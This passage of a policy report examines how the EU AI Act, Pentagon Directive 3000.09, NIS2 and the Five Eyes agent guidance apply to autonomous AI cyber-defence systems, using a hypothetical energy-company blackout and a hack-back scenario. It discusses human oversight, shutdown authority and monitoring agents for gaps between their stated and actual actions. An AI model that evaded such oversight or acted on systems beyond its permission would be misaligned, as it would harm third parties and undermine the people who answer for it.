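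The exemption also has a weak legal basis because it appears in a recital. Recitals explain a law's purpose, and the EU's Court of Justice has long held that they cannot override the articles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended text now has an article listing uses that do not count as safety components, such as user assistance, performance optimisation and automation. Cyber security is not on that list. The article's next paragraph provides that AI systems whose failure "would endanger health and safety shall qualify as safety components".

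For regulated products, the European Commission gives the example of AI that controls lift doors. The AI may be meant to move people efficiently, but it counts as a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. By the same logic, a security system's purpose would matter less than the consequences of wrongly cutting off a plant.

The company's lawyers could reasonably reply that a cut link does no damage by itself, and that the blackout also required a half-finished repair. They could point to the Commission's electricity examples, which include a forecasting tool that is not classed as high-risk even though its errors could disturb the grid, because it would cause the harm only indirectly. They could add that the amendments were meant to narrow the category, since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) criticises the old definition for covering too many systems.

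This question cannot be settled yet. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to McCann FitzGerald, they would limit the infrastructure category to organisations that governments have designated as critical entities, so the same software could be high-risk at a large power company and exempt at a small one.

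Under the most likely reading, software that only raises alerts is exempt, and software that resets accounts and isolates office laptops probably is too. But the power to cut the plant link could bring a system under Article 14. A company might respond by moving that power into a separate component with its own safeguards, which would be a sensible design even if the company did it for legal reasons.

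### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive excludes cyber systems much more plainly than the AI Act does. The 2023 version states that it does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had a similar exclusion.

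In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, said the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement to its autonomous weapons policy because other policies already governed cyber systems. His explanation concerns which policies apply to cyber systems and does not imply that those systems need less human judgement.

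The directive would not bind an energy company. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it applies only to the Department of Defense, and not even to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Its review process is still worth borrowing. According to DefenseScoop, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, and a substantial change to the algorithms, the operating environment or the enemy's expected countermeasures triggers a new review. If the energy company followed that example, the head of security would have to sign the plant rule again whenever the vendor retrained the detector.

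If both exclusions hold, neither of these rules requires anyone to give a cyber defence system a stop button or a trained overseer. The company could still owe damages under ordinary contract and negligence law, but courts apply that law after the harm has occurred.

### What managers owe under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 applies to cyber security and covers organisations including large energy companies. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* confirms that NIS2 remains fully in force despite the delay to the AI Act.

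Article 20 requires a company's management body to approve the company's measures for managing cyber risk and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of that body must take training so that they can judge those risks, and they can be liable if the company breaks the rules on such measures. The details depend on each country's law.

NIS2 places responsibility with the people who control the budget, which is nearly the reverse of a crumple zone. A board therefore cannot treat an autonomous security system as a purely technical purchase. But the directive requires measures appropriate to the risk and does not mention a human in the loop, so a board could approve full autonomy for the plant link if it could defend that choice to the regulator.

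The directive also affects who has to explain a blackout, and how soon. It defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, so an incident does not require an attacker. If the company's own security system cuts off the supply, the company will probably have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. In the early warning, the company has to say whether it suspects a malicious act, which may be difficult if the security system still classifies the engineer as an intruder.

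The maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum must be at least €40 million, which is eight times the loss from the blackout.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The most specific advice is the joint guidance on AI agents from the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate published it on 1 May 2026. The guidance covers agents built on language models, so it may not apply to security systems that use other kinds of AI.

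- **Ownership:** Organisations should define legal accountability and the ownership of risk in their policies, and assign responsibility for errors. Designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent.
- **Permissions:** An agent should have only the access its task requires, and should receive temporary credentials for high-impact actions. Human approval should come before any such action.
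- **Monitoring:** Staff should watch the agent's internal processes as well as its results, and look for differences between what it stated it would do and what it did.
- **Authority to shut down:** People should be able to interrupt a task while it is running. In August the NCSC separately advised keeping an emergency means to "pull the plug", as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports.

The advice on ownership would have been the most useful in the blackout, because someone would have been responsible for the rule on outside warnings before the hospital sent its warning.

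None of this guidance is legally binding, and no company will be fined merely for ignoring it. But ignoring it could count against a company in court, where a judge deciding what reasonable care requires may well start with what six government agencies recommended. The NCSC's August advice is also provisional. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

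The agencies recommend that organisations use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is hard to reconcile with any autonomous defence. Read literally, this rules out using an agent on the plant link, and perhaps for most of an energy company's security work. Yet the NCSC, which helped to write the recommendation, is also planning Cyber Shield, whose agents would defend power and water companies. The two are consistent only if Cyber Shield is meant to use agents much more dependable than today's.

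### Outside one's own network

All of these rules assume that the company is acting on systems it controls. Bosch and colleagues give an example of what changes when it is not. Suppose a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that takes orders from a command-and-control server, floods the energy company with traffic until its website and remote access stop working. The security system finds the server and could break in and shut it down.

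Inside the company's network, the system acts with the owner's permission, so isolating a laptop is lawful even when it is a mistake. The company has no permission to act on somebody else's server. Most countries make it a crime to enter or disable a computer without authorisation, as Britain does under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and being under attack is not normally a defence. The server may also be abroad, where another country's law applies and the police may already be watching it for evidence.

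The criminals quite possibly don't own the server either. They may have hijacked a small firm's machine or rented space on one that also hosts a dentist's appointment system. If the security system wipes it, the dentist suffers a loss but had no part in the decision, has no contract with the energy company and doesn't know whom to call. An attacker could also plant false evidence so that the system strikes a hospital's server.

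Lawful takedowns usually go through courts or the police, and they can still go wrong. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a US court to give it control of internet domains belonging to No-IP, a service that criminals were using to reach infected computers. A technical error then cut off some of No-IP's legitimate customers. This happened despite the involvement of lawyers and a judge and weeks of preparation, whereas an autonomous system would have had only seconds to act.

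Legal limits like these are partly why Bosch and colleagues keep Athena inside the organisation's own network in most cases. From there, the energy company can block the flood at its firewall, ask its internet provider to filter the traffic, and send the server's address to the police.

The edge of that network can be hard to find, according to the same paper, because cloud services blur the boundary between a company's own IT and other people's. The company may rent the server that its security system is about to isolate, and the turbine firm may own the device at the far end of the plant link. Each contract should therefore specify which actions the system may take on the other party's equipment, and whom it must ask before taking any others.
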